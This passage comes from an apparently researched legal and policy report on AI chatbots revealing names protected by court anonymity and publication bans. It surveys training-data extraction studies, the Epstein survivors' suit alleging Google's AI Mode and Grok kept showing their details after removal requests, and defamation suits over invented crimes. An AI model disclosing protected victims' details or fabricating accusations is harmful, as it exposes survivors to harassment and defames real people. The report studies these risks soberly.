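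When the prompt contained only a name, about 80% of the email addresses that the models got right were Gmail addresses, mostly in a common pattern such as first name, dot, last name. If the prompt contained strong clues, the models could also produce addresses that had never been in their training data and so could not have been memorized.

Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier work greatly overstated the privacy risk. Their case is strong for contact details, and some of the email addresses in the Pythia study were probably guesses too. But their method also excludes any memorized address whose prompt happened to contain a clue. Hubble shows that models can memorize personal details. Its larger model learned to complete random identification numbers that it could not have guessed. The two studies are compatible if most contact details appear only a few times on the web, since Hubble also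 found little memorization after one copy.

The test would have to change for court records, where the clue to a person's name might be a relative's surname, an initial left in an anonymized judgment, or an email address in an exhibit. A fair test would exclude prompts with such clues, or compare them with prompts from judgments the model had never seen.

### Questions in another language

Nazare and colleagues asked whether prompts in another language could extract English training data. They collected thousands of passages that led up to a Twitter handle, email address or phone number in the web part of the Pile, and translated them into French, German, Italian and Spanish. The seven models they tested still produced many of the same details. For one Llama model, the Italian prompts recovered 91% as many Twitter handles as the English originals. The best rate was 69% for email addresses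 and 29% for phone numbers. Models trained mainly on English did much worse with translated prompts, and two of them lost nearly all the phone numbers.

Some of this may again be guesswork. A faithful translation leaves people's names unchanged, and a Twitter handle often resembles its owner's name, so a model could guess one from the other. Phone numbers, which don't resemble names, were the hardest to recover in translation, as one would expect if the models relied partly on such clues. Nazare and colleagues searched the web for a sample of their translations and found no copies, so the models had almost certainly not learned from the translated text. Unlike Luo and colleagues, they did not exclude prompts that contained much of the answer.

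Rewording the prompts reduced extraction more than translating them did. When Nazare and colleagues rephrased the English prompts in English, they extracted only a quarter to a third as many handles and email addresses. When they both rephrased and translated the prompts, they extracted about a tenth as many as with the originals. This does not necessarily contradict Hubble's result, because Nazare and colleagues changed only the prompts, whereas Wei and colleagues varied the training data. A reworded prompt works badly if the model has mostly learned one fixed text, but it should work better if the training data includes many versions of the story, as it does for a widely reported case.

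### "LLMs are not databases"

Lawyers and policymakers draw different conclusions from this research. In *LLMs Are Not Databases*, a brief for the International Center for Law & Economics, Stout (2026) argues against treating a model as a store of personal records. A database has an entry for each person that its owner can look up, whereas a model has parameters that represent the probabilities of word sequences, and most of what it writes is new text. Stout reports that recent large models reproduce about 1 to 4% of test passages from their training data, that these are mostly repeated or highly predictable text, and that extraction usually takes contrived prompts. A model may also invent claims about a person, which are not evidence of what was in its training data. He concludes that the risk to privacy arises mainly when a model outputs personal information, and that the law should focus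 on those outputs.

The description of how models work is accurate, and the warning about invented statements agrees with what Luo and colleagues found. But a named person may still have reason to worry. Hubble's larger model stored probabilities rather than database entries, yet after training on 16 copies of the text, it could supply the missing details about Strasbourg applicants almost every time. Those applicants would hardly notice the difference from a database.

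The low average is weaker evidence than it seems because it combines ordinary passages, most of which appeared rarely in the training data, with the few that appeared hundreds of times. In Hubble, memorization ranged from almost none to almost complete depending on the number of copies, and an average would have described neither end. For someone whose case was widely reported, the relevant rate is the one for texts copied as widely as theirs.

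Stout accepts part of this. He notes that tests on ordinary text don't settle whether a model will output sensitive personal information, and he makes an exception for details that appear repeatedly across the web. He expects the people at risk to be public figures, academics, journalists and others with a large online presence. But court cases can give a large online presence to people who never sought it. The victim of a notorious crime may appear in the trial judgment, two appeals and hundreds of articles, and have as large a presence as a minor politician. Stout is probably right, though, about the neighbour in an unreported custody case.

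The point about contrived prompts is also less reassuring for judgments than for private letters. An attacker rarely has the text that precedes a secret in a letter, but courts publish the text around a name, and a copy with the name removed may be easy to find online. If the model has learned facts about a person from varied coverage, an ordinary question may be enough to elicit them.

None of these studies measured how often a deployed chatbot gives out the name of a real victim or witness from memory. Wei and colleagues tested for the names of real Strasbourg applicants, but only in models they had built for research. The studies of finished models looked for contact details and handles, and did not test commercial chatbots, which may refuse a question that the underlying model would answer. Almost every result here depends on how many copies of a case the corpus contained, which outsiders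 don't know for most commercial models. A direct test would require a list of victims' names and a way to keep the chatbot from looking the answers up. Where a publication ban protects those names, researchers would have to ask a lawyer before testing.

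## What changes when an AI system gives out a name on request?

A name in a chatbot's answer can come from the model's training data, from a page the chatbot has just looked up, or from a wrong guess.

### Recall, retrieval and false association

An AI system can usually recall a name from the model's parameters only if the name appears many times in the training data, but it can retrieve a name from a single page. The system is therefore unlikely to recall the neighbour in the custody case, but it could still find the name if the affidavit is on an open page that a search engine has indexed.

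False association occurs when a system links a real name to the wrong case, or to the wrong role in the right case. A model that has not stored the correct name may supply another that fits the sentence. Holmen in Norway and Bernklau, a German court reporter, have both complained about chatbots that falsely described them as criminals.

An AI system that looks up sources can still attribute crimes to the wrong person. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes a lawsuit by James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series "Black Bird". Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. An earlier version allegedly cited Wikipedia for the life sentence, but Keene says the article contained no such claim. The series is about his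 attempts to get a confession from a suspected serial killer, so the software may have confused the two men. If the allegation is right, the reference to Wikipedia made a false answer look more trustworthy.

### Two directions of search

A person can start with a name and look for a case, or start with a case and look for a name that a court has hidden. An employer who types in the neighbour's name might learn about the custody dispute without having known there was one. A parent at the child's school might have heard about the dispute and want to know whose family it was.

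The two searches remove different kinds of obscurity. In Hartzog and Stutzman's terms, going from a name to a case mostly increases search visibility, because the searcher no longer needs to know which court to try. It also adds clarity, since the system turns terse docket entries into a readable story. Going from a case to a name adds identification. Anonymized judgments and publication bans, including the orders behind New Zealand's suppressed names, rely only on preventing that identification.

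Neither search gets the system past a login, but the system can read a document without one if somebody has already copied it to an open page.

| | Courthouse visit | Docket search | Question to an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the searcher needs first | The right courthouse, and usually a party's name or case number | A party's name or case number | A name, or a description of the case |
| Effort | A trip during office hours | Minutes, often with a login or fee | Seconds, often free |
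| From a name to a case | One court at a time, parties only | Many courts, mostly parties | Anyone named in text that the system can find or recall |
| From a case to a hidden name | Possible if the file is open | Not if the docket uses initials or a pseudonym | Possible if the name is in any such text, but it may be the wrong name |

The table understates the difference between getting documents and getting a summary of them. Someone at a courthouse or on a docket site has to read the documents. An AI search tool can split a question into several searches, run them at the same time and combine the results. Its answer can resemble the compiled summary that troubled Justice Stevens in the rap sheet case, except that anyone can ask for one and nobody has to maintain the file.

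Courts still deliberately use the older barriers to access. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jane Doe 1 v. United States of America*, a case summary with the docket attached, the transcript of an August 2026 hearing in San Jose stays off PACER until December 10. Until then, people must buy it or read it on a terminal at the clerk's office, which gives the parties time to ask for private details to be removed. The lawsuit is about what happens when a government publishes information and removes details only afterward.

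### The Epstein files

Jeffrey Epstein was a convicted sex offender who died in custody in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. In November 2025 Congress passed the Epstein Files Transparency Act, which required the release of the government's unclassified files on his investigation and prosecution, with an exception for victims' personal information. Between December 19 and January 30 the Justice Department put millions of pages online, including victims' statements, witness interviews and correspondence. Some of the pages still contained survivors' names, telephone numbers, email addresses, home cities, occupations or photographs.

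The account of how this happened comes mainly from the survivors' side. In Erickson Kramer Osborne's *Class Action Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Damages* (2026), the first plaintiff's lawyers allege that the release identified about 100 survivors. They say that some black boxes covered text without deleting it, that some files kept sensitive text in their metadata, and that whole batches of foreign-language documents were never checked for victims' details. They also say that jigsaw identification was possible because different documents left different details about the same person visible.

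The Department blamed human and technical errors. In a statement quoted in CP24's *Epstein survivors sue Justice Department and Google over release of private information* (2026), it said that 500 reviewers had looked at the files to protect victims and that 0.1% of the released pages contained unredacted details. That error rate is low for a review of this size, but it amounts to 3,000 of the three million pages.

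Survivors complained to the two federal judges who had presided over the criminal cases against Epstein and his associate Ghislaine Maxwell. One judge held hearings and told the government to fix the problem, and on February 5 officials reported that they had withdrawn at least 9,500 documents. The other required a progress report on the documents that fell under the Maxwell case's protective order, but pointed out that most of the release was outside the court's authority. Judges can seal court files, but most of these were investigators' files, over which the judges had much less control.

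### What the survivors say the AI tools did

A survivor suing as Jane Doe 1 filed the case on March 26, 2026, against the United States and Google. She alleges that Google had indexed the files and that its AI Mode, a search tool that replies in prose, kept giving out her details after the government had withdrawn them. When someone asked AI Mode about her by her real name, it allegedly confirmed that she was in the files and displayed her full email address as a link, so a stranger could start writing to her with one click.

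According to Erickson Kramer Osborne, this happened repeatedly and on several devices, weeks after she first asked Google to remove the information. The lawyers say they and their client sent notices in February and March that listed specific web addresses. The lawyers also say strangers have called, emailed and threatened survivors and accused them of conspiring with Epstein.

The quoted answer shows a search from a name to a case, since the person asking already knew who the plaintiff was. The lawyers also allege that AI Mode names survivors in response to general questions about Epstein, which would be a search from a case to hidden names. This allegation is more serious because it would expose survivors to strangers who had never heard of them, but the complaint includes no quoted example of it.

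Everything in the account points to retrieval. AI Mode works by running searches, and its answer came within weeks of the documents' release and referred to both the documents and searchable copies of them. The case is therefore evidence about answer engines, which are search tools that write a reply instead of listing links, and not evidence that any model memorized a survivor's name. Most of these documents are not court records, but a court record on an open page would be just as easy to retrieve.

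The complaint alleges that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity gave no victim-related information in "similar repeated testing". The lawyers don't say how many tests they ran, on what dates or with which settings, and they had an interest in the result. Even if the comparison is accurate, it doesn't show whether the other companies filtered out the names, their models declined to answer, or their search tools hadn't found the documents. It still matters for the negligence claim, because a court deciding whether Google took reasonable care would want to know that three competitors had avoided the problem, whether or not they did so deliberately.

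### The case since March

On June 8 four more survivors joined as Jane Does 2 to 5, and the plaintiffs added xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, as a defendant. They allege that both companies kept displaying survivors' details in search results and AI tools after the Justice Department had removed or redacted them and survivors had asked the companies to stop. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse also records an allegation that some names, email addresses and photographs were still fully viewable in July. This could complicate the case against the companies, because if any of the material was still on the government's site, an AI tool that retrieved it was repeating a current official page, not an outdated copy.

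The plaintiffs want to represent everyone whose details the government disclosed. Their claim against the United States relies on the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts what federal agencies may disclose about people and provides for at least $1,000 per person if a violation was intentional or willful. They bring four claims against Google and xAI under California law: unfair competition, invasion of privacy, negligence and negligent infliction of emotional distress. They want damages and an order requiring the companies to remove the details and keep the documents out of search results.

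California also has a law against doxxing, or publishing someone's details so that others will harass or frighten them. The original complaint cites the law but includes no claim under it, because the lawyers first wanted evidence of Google's intent, which they have not been able to get. On September 28, Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi paused discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents, for Google and xAI, saying she could decide their motion to dismiss from the pleadings alone. She refused the government the same pause because its motion depended more on facts and the government alone held some of the information.

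The plaintiffs filed a second amended complaint on November 13, though the docket lists only four of the five women as filing it. DeMarchi denied Google and xAI's motion as moot the same day, because the new complaint had replaced the one they were challenging, and left them free to file another. On November 26, IBTimes UK's *Judge Allows Epstein Survivors' Privacy Lawsuit to Proceed* (2026) reported that a federal judge had let the Privacy Act claim against the Justice Department go ahead. The Privacy Act applies to federal agencies, so that decision doesn't resolve any question about AI answers. The docket up to November 16 contains no ruling on whether the alleged answers were unlawful, and no court has yet found that they happened as described. The July schedule sets the hearing on whether the case can proceed as a class action for September 2027.

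### The defence, and Section 230

All three defendants asked the court in August to dismiss the claims. Law360's *DOJ Says Revealing Epstein Survivor IDs Wasn't Intentional* summarises their argument that the disclosure wasn't willful. This directly answers the Privacy Act claim, which requires an intentional or willful violation. The plaintiffs reply that the Department knew its review tools were inadequate and chose speed and volume anyway. The defendants' argument helps Google and xAI much less, because negligence doesn't have to be willful.

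The companies' obvious defence is Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why people can rarely sue a search engine over the pages in its results. Neither Law360's summary nor the original complaint mentions the statute. Particle News' *Epstein survivors sue Justice Department and Google over unredacted files* suggests that the case could clarify whether Section 230 covers AI features. The discovery order is consistent with such a defence, which a judge can often decide without evidence, but it doesn't show that the companies raised one.

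The protection does not cover information that the service itself helped to create or develop. The plaintiff's lawyers seem to have written the complaint with this in mind. They call AI Mode's answers "unique, Google-created content" and describe AI Mode as a content generator, not a neutral index. They are surely right about the wording of the answer, since no one else wrote those sentences.

Google could reply that the name, the email address and the connection with Epstein all came from the government's files, and that rearranging somebody else's facts doesn't create them. In earlier cases, the federal appeals court that covers California has asked whether a service contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. Under that test, Google has a reasonable argument about the name, because the harm comes from a fact that the Justice Department published, but a weaker one about the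 email link if its own software added it. Courts have generally held that Section 230 protects a service even after someone has complained, so if it applies, the removal requests that Google allegedly ignored would matter little.

Without Section 230, the plaintiffs would still have to prove their claims. For invasion of privacy, they must show that Google publicly disclosed private information, that a reasonable person would find the disclosure highly offensive, and that the public had no legitimate concern with it. The offensiveness is hard to dispute, but they would have more difficulty showing that a name was still private after the government had put it on a public website. The rap sheet decision helps them only by analogy, because the records in that case were hard to find, whereas these were online for anyone to search.

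### When the answer is false

None of the survivors' claims is for defamation, which requires a false statement. The information AI Mode allegedly revealed about Jane Doe 1 was harmful because it was true. Someone whom a system wrongly connects with a crime has no secret to protect but can sue for defamation.

The Delaware Superior Court allowed a claim of this kind to proceed on July 24, 2026, in *Starbuck v. Google*, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Robby Starbuck, an American activist, alleges that Google's chatbot Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, falsely accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a well-known white supremacist. He says that Google's AI portrayed him as a child rapist and as having an assault conviction. Judge Meghan Adams called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" but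 relied on ordinary defamation precedents. At this stage a judge asks whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, so the ruling doesn't establish that Bard said these things or that Google is liable for them.

Part of the ruling is hard to accept on technical grounds. Starbuck claims that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, and he says he learned this from the chatbot. Adams declined to rule out, before any discovery, that the system could review and understand its own programming. That may be proper caution for a judge, but the chatbot's statement is very weak evidence, because a chatbot that can invent a conviction can just as easily invent an account of how its developers built it.

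Section 230 should also be a weaker defence against false association than against retrieval. If Wikipedia had said that Keene was serving a life sentence, Google could argue that it only passed on what someone else wrote. If the article said no such thing, as Keene alleges, it is hard to name anyone but Google who provided the information. A judge in Illinois let part of Keene's case go ahead in September 2026, and Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14.

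A false answer may be harder to stop than a true one. The survivors' lawyers could send Google a list of web addresses to remove. If no page contains the claim, Keene has no addresses to send, and the system may word the claim differently each time. Bot Mutiny reports Keene's allegation that the false statements continued until at least late September 2026, long after he says he told the company about them.

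## Can a publication ban bind an AI system?

The Epstein survivors are suing under privacy and negligence law. In Canada, England, New Zealand or Australia, a publication ban usually protects people who report a sexual offence more directly, by making it a crime to name them. Legislatures wrote these bans for newspapers and broadcasters, whose editors can find out about an order and cut a name in time. Nobody edits a chatbot's answer before the user reads it, so it is unclear whether anyone publishes the name in the legal sense and, if so, whether that person knows enough to be guilty.

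### How a ban works

Under section 486.4 of Justice Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985), a judge can forbid anyone to publish, broadcast or transmit information that could identify a victim or witness. In sexual offence cases, the judge must do so if the victim, the prosecutor or a witness under 18 asks. According to a Government of Canada guide (2024), the ban applies to everyone, and identifying information can include the place of the offence or the name of the accused. The Youth Criminal Justice Act separately protects the identity of young people charged with offences, as the law firm Mass Tsang notes.

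In England and Wales, the *Sexual Offences (Amendment) Act 1992* bans publishing the identity of a sexual offence complainant, and the ban applies without a court order. It begins when someone makes the allegation and lasts for the complainant's lifetime. It covers the complainant's name, address, school, workplace and picture if publishing them is likely to lead the public to identify the complainant. A judge can lift the ban in limited circumstances, for example when a defendant needs witnesses to come forward.

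The table compares these rules with New Zealand's Criminal Procedure Act 2011 and the Court Suppression and Non-publication Orders Act 2010 of New South Wales, Australia.

| | Canada (s. 486.4) | England and Wales (1992 Act) | New Zealand | New South Wales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it starts | Judge's order | Automatically | Judge's order, or automatically for sexual offence complainants and child witnesses | Judge's order |
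| What counts as publishing | Not defined | Communicating to the public or a section of it | Not defined | Disseminating to the public or a section of it, or giving them access |
| Knowledge | Not mentioned | Defence for those with no reason to suspect | Needed only for the more serious offence | Recklessness is enough |
| When it ends | When a court lifts it | When the complainant dies | When the order provides, or never | After the period set in the order |
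| Maximum fine for a company | C$100,000 | Unlimited | NZ$100,000 | A$550,000 |

Most of these fines would be minor for a large AI company, but individuals can also be imprisoned under all of these laws except the English one. Courts can also punish a breach as contempt. *Siemer v The Solicitor-General* (New Zealand Court of Appeal, 2012) concerned a man whom a court had sentenced to six weeks in prison for posting articles on websites about a case under a suppression order.

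Under the English Act, the people guilty of an offence are the proprietor, editor and publisher of a newspaper, the company behind a broadcast and whoever does an editor's job on it, and, for anything else, "any person publishing it". A chatbot would fall into the last group, and its publisher would most likely be the company that runs it. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes a case in which a reporter identified a complainant in a live report. Prosecutors charged the head of output, who had checked the script beforehand, but the court acquitted him. A chatbot has no script to check, and a prosecutor would have to argue that the company is responsible for words that none of its staff chose or saw.

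Northern Ireland has added exemptions to the same Act for internet services that only carry or temporarily store what their users send. A service doesn't qualify as a carrier if it selects or modifies the information, and a chatbot does both when it composes its own answer.

### Google's answers in New Zealand

RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported in 2025 that Google had been giving out suppressed names in AI Overviews and in a feature that lists what other people have searched for (Strang, *Google's AI breaching NZ name suppressions*). RNZ could describe only one case, involving a former political party president who had abused two teenage boys in the 1990s. His suppression had lapsed after two years, but a simple search the year before could return his name.

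Strang does not explain how the names got there. AI Overviews probably found them on open pages. The related searches may have come from people who knew the name and typed it into Google. In that case, the feature spread the name without any language model recalling or retrieving it.

Steven Price, a media law expert at Victoria University, was not surprised. He told RNZ that people had always put suppressed names online for others to find, and that celebrities who obtained suppression could expect people to try to guess who they were. He said that only about a dozen cases a year involved suppression for someone well known. Suppression occurs in about 1% of all cases, mostly to protect children or victims of sexual assault. Price would be more worried if Google's AI named victims, but he thought it very unlikely that it could get their names.

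He is probably right about most victims, because few strangers try to guess who they are. But retrieval needs only one open page, which could come from a careless relative or, as the Epstein survivors allege, a government. We can't tell from RNZ's finding about well-known defendants how often this happens to victims.

Judith Collins, then Attorney-General, said nobody had raised the issue with her. Google had not answered RNZ's questions when the report came out, or when the NZ Herald carried it.

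The headline accuses Google's AI of breaching the orders, but RNZ mentions no ruling that it did. It would help a prosecutor that New Zealand's less serious offence doesn't require intention. However, the offence exempts anyone who hosts material on a website or retrieval system, unless they put the specific information there themselves. Google could rely on this exemption for a link to someone else's page, but would have more trouble doing so for an AI Overview, because its own software generated the text.

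### An answer to one user

The 1992 Act requires a publication to be "addressed to the public at large or any section of the public". A developer could argue in England that most chatbot answers don't meet this test because they go to one person. A prosecutor could reply that the service is open to everyone and would give the name to anybody who asked. The prosecutor has the better argument if the system reliably gives the name, and a weaker one if the name came up once in a thousand attempts. But even a system that rarely gives the name will probably disclose it repeatedly if enough people ask.

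New Zealand has a more developed answer, from a case unrelated to AI. A judge had suppressed the name of a university employee who had pleaded guilty to a violent offence against his spouse. The information reached the university, and a small group of staff shared it. The New Zealand Supreme Court (2017) had to decide whether the staff had published it.

The court held that publication generally means telling the public or a section of it, but that telling one other person also counts if it would "undermine the very purpose" of the order. It had in mind a witness who might be harmed if a single person learned the name. The court made an exception for recipients who have a genuine need to know, judged objectively. The university had such a need because the man's job included protecting students on campus.

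By this test, a chatbot that gives a protected witness's name to one dangerous person has probably published it, even if nobody else sees the answer. The same answer to someone with a genuine need to know might be lawful. A person who discloses a name usually knows whom they are telling, but a chatbot cannot reliably distinguish a worried employer from a curious neighbour, so a cautious developer would have to withhold the name from both.

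A New Zealand ban applies only to a report or account of the case. The New Zealand Supreme Court has discussed an earlier decision that interpreted those words broadly enough to cover a blog post. A chatbot's summary of a case should count too. But a chatbot can say that a child won a swimming race without breaching a ban on naming that child as a victim, as long as it doesn't connect the two.

### An order made before training

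Suppose the judge in the custody case bans publication of the child's name. Someone posts it on a forum anyway, and a developer later trains a model on the forum.

Training is probably not publication in itself, because the developer copies the text onto its own machines and communicates it to nobody. A corpus builder who offers the text for download does communicate it. Releasing a model's parameters is harder to classify, because nobody can read a name in them but someone might extract it. The New South Wales definition of publication includes giving the public access, so it is the most likely to cover a name that users can extract. No court seems to have tested this.

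A chatbot's answer that links the child to the dispute would most clearly count as publication. A developer that had never heard of the dispute would not intend to breach the order. In a sexual offence case, the English Act would excuse such a developer if it could prove that it neither suspected nor had reason to suspect that its publication contained the protected matter. But every large developer knows that the web contains some banned names. If that general knowledge counts as reason to suspect, the defence is useless to AI companies. A narrower reading, in which only knowledge about the particular person counts, fits the wording better because the defence refers to "the matter in question". On that reading, the defence would protect a developer until it received a complaint, such as a letter from the complainant's lawyer.

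### An order made after training

In March 2016 CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, published two online articles with the name and photograph of a 14-year-old girl who had been killed in Alberta. Days later, a judge banned publication of anything that could identify her. CBC left the articles up, according to ABlawg, a University of Calgary law blog. Prosecutors asked a court to hold CBC in criminal contempt and order it to remove the information identifying her. A trial judge acquitted CBC. The Supreme Court of Canada decided 9–0 that CBC should not have had to remove the articles, according to infonews.ca's *Supreme Court sides with CBC in publication ban case*.

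The Alberta Court of Appeal then considered whether leaving an article online counts as publishing it. According to Canadian Media Lawyers' summary of the judgment, *R v Canadian Broadcasting Corporation* (2018), the Criminal Code doesn't define "published", and the court found both a broad and a narrow reading plausible. It adopted the narrow reading because this was a criminal matter, so the ban did not cover identifying information that CBC had put online before the order. Parliament would have to amend the law to change that result.

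This helps a corpus builder in Canada whose dataset was online before the ban, but it does little for a chatbot's developer. The court borrowed from defamation law, where publishing requires an act that conveys something to at least one other person. CBC did nothing after the ban, but a chatbot composes a new sentence each time someone asks. Users search an archive themselves, whereas the developer's system writes the answer for them, which weakens the argument that the developer, too, merely left an old model running.

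Other statutes leave less room for the argument. Canada's Youth Criminal Justice Act defines publication as making information "known or accessible" to the general public, and New South Wales has a similar rule about giving access. A developer might therefore have to act on an old corpus in Sydney even though it could lawfully leave the same corpus alone in Alberta.

The developer would also have to learn of the new order. A court can tell a newspaper's lawyer which two articles are at issue, but the court and the developer might not know whether a model has memorized the girl's name.

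### An order that lapses

In October 2026 an English judge warned the public not to identify a celebrity who was trying to keep sexual misconduct allegations out of the press. TMZ's *Judge Warns Against Outing Anonymous Celebrity Amid Sex Scandal, Suicide Fears* (2026) reported that people who did so could go to prison. By November 12 the celebrity had lost and the press had named him. An AI system's answer identifying him might have been contempt in October, but by then it would have repeated ordinary news.

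A retrieval system can adjust quickly when a publication ban ends if it finds current pages and its operator keeps track of orders. A developer that blocks names with a fixed list must remember to remove them. Leaving a name on the list is not an offence, but it withholds lawful information, such as the conviction of a politician whose name suppression has ended.

The end date can depend on where the reader is. The English ban ends when the complainant dies, but under the same *Sexual Offences (Amendment) Act 1992*, the ban in Northern Ireland continues for another 25 years, which a court can shorten or extend. An answer identifying a complainant who died last year could be lawful in Liverpool but a crime in Belfast. Courts may also end orders that seemed permanent. The Irish Times' *Lifetime anonymity orders protecting NI defendants to be contested* (2026) reported in November that the celebrity's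 failed case would lead to challenges to orders protecting defendants in Northern Ireland for life.

### A foreign developer

Most developers of the leading chatbots are American, and a national publication ban generally doesn't apply abroad. *AML v LMA* (2025), an injunction the English High Court granted that May to a claimant with convincing evidence of blackmail, specifies whom it covers. Apart from the defendant and his agents, it affects people abroad only if a foreign court enforces it or if they meet three conditions. They must be subject to the English court's jurisdiction, have received written notice at a home or business address in England or Wales, and be able to prevent a breach abroad. An American developer with a London office might meet all three after a solicitor delivers the order there, but one with no presence in the country would not.

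A British case could show how willing English courts are to order changes to a foreign company's AI system. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jess Asato, a Labour MP, has asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into its chatbot to stop it making sexualised images of her. Her claim concerns images rather than a protected name, but if the court grants the order, lawyers who want a name blocked could use it as a model.

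Enforcing such an order in the United States would be difficult. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order requiring Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. A federal court in California then blocked enforcement of the order in the United States, relying on Section 230. A foreign ban on publishing a person's true name would also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

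### The American cases

Three US Supreme Court decisions largely protect people who publish lawfully obtained names. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), a television reporter broadcast the name of a young woman who had died after a rape. He had found her name in indictments that a court clerk let him read. Her father sued for invasion of privacy, relying on a Georgia law that made it a crime to publish a rape victim's name. The Court held that a state may not punish someone for accurately publishing a name from court records open to the public. It added that states that want to protect privacy should keep the information out of those records.

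*Smith v. Daily Mail* (1979) went beyond court records. Two West Virginia newspapers had named a 14-year-old accused of shooting a classmate, after reporters learned the name from witnesses, police and a prosecutor. State law forbade publishing the name without a judge's permission. The Court held that a state may not punish the publication of lawfully obtained, truthful information about a matter of public significance unless the punishment is needed to serve an interest "of the highest order."

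The third case, *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), resembles the Epstein release most closely. A sheriff's department put a report with a rape victim's full name in its pressroom, and a trainee reporter copied it. The newspaper printed the name, against its own policy, and a jury awarded the woman $100,000. The Supreme Court reversed, partly because the government had released the name itself. It also objected that Florida punished the mass media for naming a victim but not a person who maliciously spread the name among neighbours. The Court left open whether a narrower law could pass the test.

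These decisions would give a developer a strong defence if its chatbot repeated a name from an open American court file. They are less certain to help if the name came from a leak or if the output isn't speech. Character Technologies raised the speech question when a mother sued it over a chatbot's role in her 14-year-old son's suicide. *When AI Speaks, Can Its Developer Claim Freedom of Expression?* (Huq, 2026) explains that the federal court allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive information. But in May 2025 the judge was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants hadn't explained why words strung together by a model should count as speech.

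Even if the output isn't the developer's speech, a ban would still keep true information from users who want to read it. American courts probably wouldn't let states forbid that freely, so American judges mostly protect names by keeping them out of court filings, which prevents crawlers from collecting them there. In July 2026, for example, a federal judge in California let women suing xAI over sexual deepfakes remain pseudonymous, as Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports.

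### Telling developers about an order

British Columbia's courts tell the media about bans through a searchable website. One entry in the Supreme Court of British Columbia's *Publication Ban Notification Project* (2025) lists a ban that prohibits "all persons" from publicly transmitting a plaintiff's name or identifying features. The entry gives the date, the court registry, a file number and the initials A.B., but not the plaintiff's name.

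This works for a journalist who is covering the case and already knows who A.B. is. A developer can learn from it that a ban exists, but not which name to remove. The developer could send someone to read the court file, if it's open, but no company will do that for every case in every country where people use its chatbot.

Many publication bans never appear online. In Ontario, *Guidelines* on publication bans explain that court staff mark the ban on the charging document. Members of the public may read and photocopy files from bail hearings under a ban, but may not publish what the ban covers. A scan that omits the marked page contains no warning. The Canadian Journalism Foundation warns reporters that some automatic bans are unlikely to be mentioned in court, so they need to know the law beforehand. In the case behind the New Zealand Court of Appeal's *Haden v New Zealand Police* (2021),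 a disciplinary tribunal had announced a suppression order orally but left it out of its written penalty decision, so software that read only that decision would have missed the order. Police still prosecuted a woman for breaching it, and a court convicted her.

English injunctions can reach outsiders more directly. Under the order in *AML v LMA*, anyone who knows of it and knowingly helps someone to breach it commits contempt. The claimant's lawyers can therefore bind a newspaper, or a developer with a British office, by sending it a copy. When the order ends, the claimant must also tell everyone who was notified of it, which would prevent names from staying blocked too long.

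The High Court of Justice published this order on the judiciary's website without the confidential schedules, which contain the private information. A developer whose crawler collected the public version would still not know whom the order protects. A notified company's lawyers can ask for more of the documents if they promise in writing to use them only for the proceedings. It is unclear whether that promise would allow an engineer to put the claimant's name into an output filter, so a careful lawyer would ask the judge first.

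### A list of protected names

Courts could instead send developers a list of every protected name. The list would have to link each name to its case, because a ban usually forbids only revealing that link, and blocking every mention of a common name would affect thousands of unrelated people. Dozens of companies in several countries would then hold a directory of rape complainants, abused children and endangered witnesses, and one leak would do more damage than most of the breaches the list was meant to prevent.

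Sending developers hashes instead of names would not make the list safe. A hash is a string of characters that a program computes from a name and that can't be directly reversed, but anyone who obtained the hashes could compute them for every name in a telephone directory and look for matches. This would take an ordinary computer seconds or minutes. If the court instead kept the list and answered developers' queries one at a time, anyone with access to the service could test a suspicion by submitting a name. A chatbot's refusal to discuss one particular person in connection with a case can also suggest that the person is on the list.

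For automatic bans, developers don't need a list of names. They could instruct a chatbot never to identify the complainant in a sexual offence case or a child in a criminal case. The rule would need an exception for complainants who have chosen to speak publicly, but it would cover most of the people Price described as the usual beneficiaries of suppression, and nobody would have to send their names anywhere.

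A general rule works less well for orders that depend on a judge's decision, such as the one protecting the New Zealand politician, because two defendants can face the same charge and only one may have suppression. A developer has to know about the particular case to comply with such an order. Notifying a few large companies directly, under strict confidentiality, carries less risk than circulating a shared list, but it would not affect a model that someone has downloaded and runs at home.

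## How do courts in different countries remove names from judgments?

If a court removes a name from a judgment before publishing it, the court doesn't need to tell AI developers whom it is protecting. Some courts remove names for almost everyone, others only for people who have a particular reason to be protected. Judgments in the United States, Canada, England and Wales, and India normally name the people involved. German, French, Swiss and Finnish courts remove private individuals' names from the judgments they put online. The EU Court of Justice has done the same since July 2018 in cases that national courts refer to it.

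Hearings are usually public under both systems, so a reporter may still learn a name and print it.

| | Default | Who removes names | Usual method | Main exceptions to the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | Publish | Whoever files the document | Initials | Children, and people a judge allows to use a pseudonym |
| Canada | Publish | Judge | Initials | People under a publication ban, and Quebec family cases |
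| England and Wales | Publish | Judge | Letters or initials | Sexual offence complainants, children and most family cases |
| India | Publish | Judge | A letter or a description | Rape victims and children |
| Germany | Remove | Court staff | Initials or blanks | Judges, in many courts |
| France | Remove | The Cour de cassation, for all civil and criminal courts | Letters in brackets | Judges, clerks and lawyers |
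| Switzerland (Federal Supreme Court) | Remove | Court staff | A letter followed by a line | Judges and lawyers |
| Finland | Remove | Court staff | Letters | Judges |
| EU Court of Justice | Remove, in referred cases | Court staff | Initials, and invented case names since 2023 | Companies |

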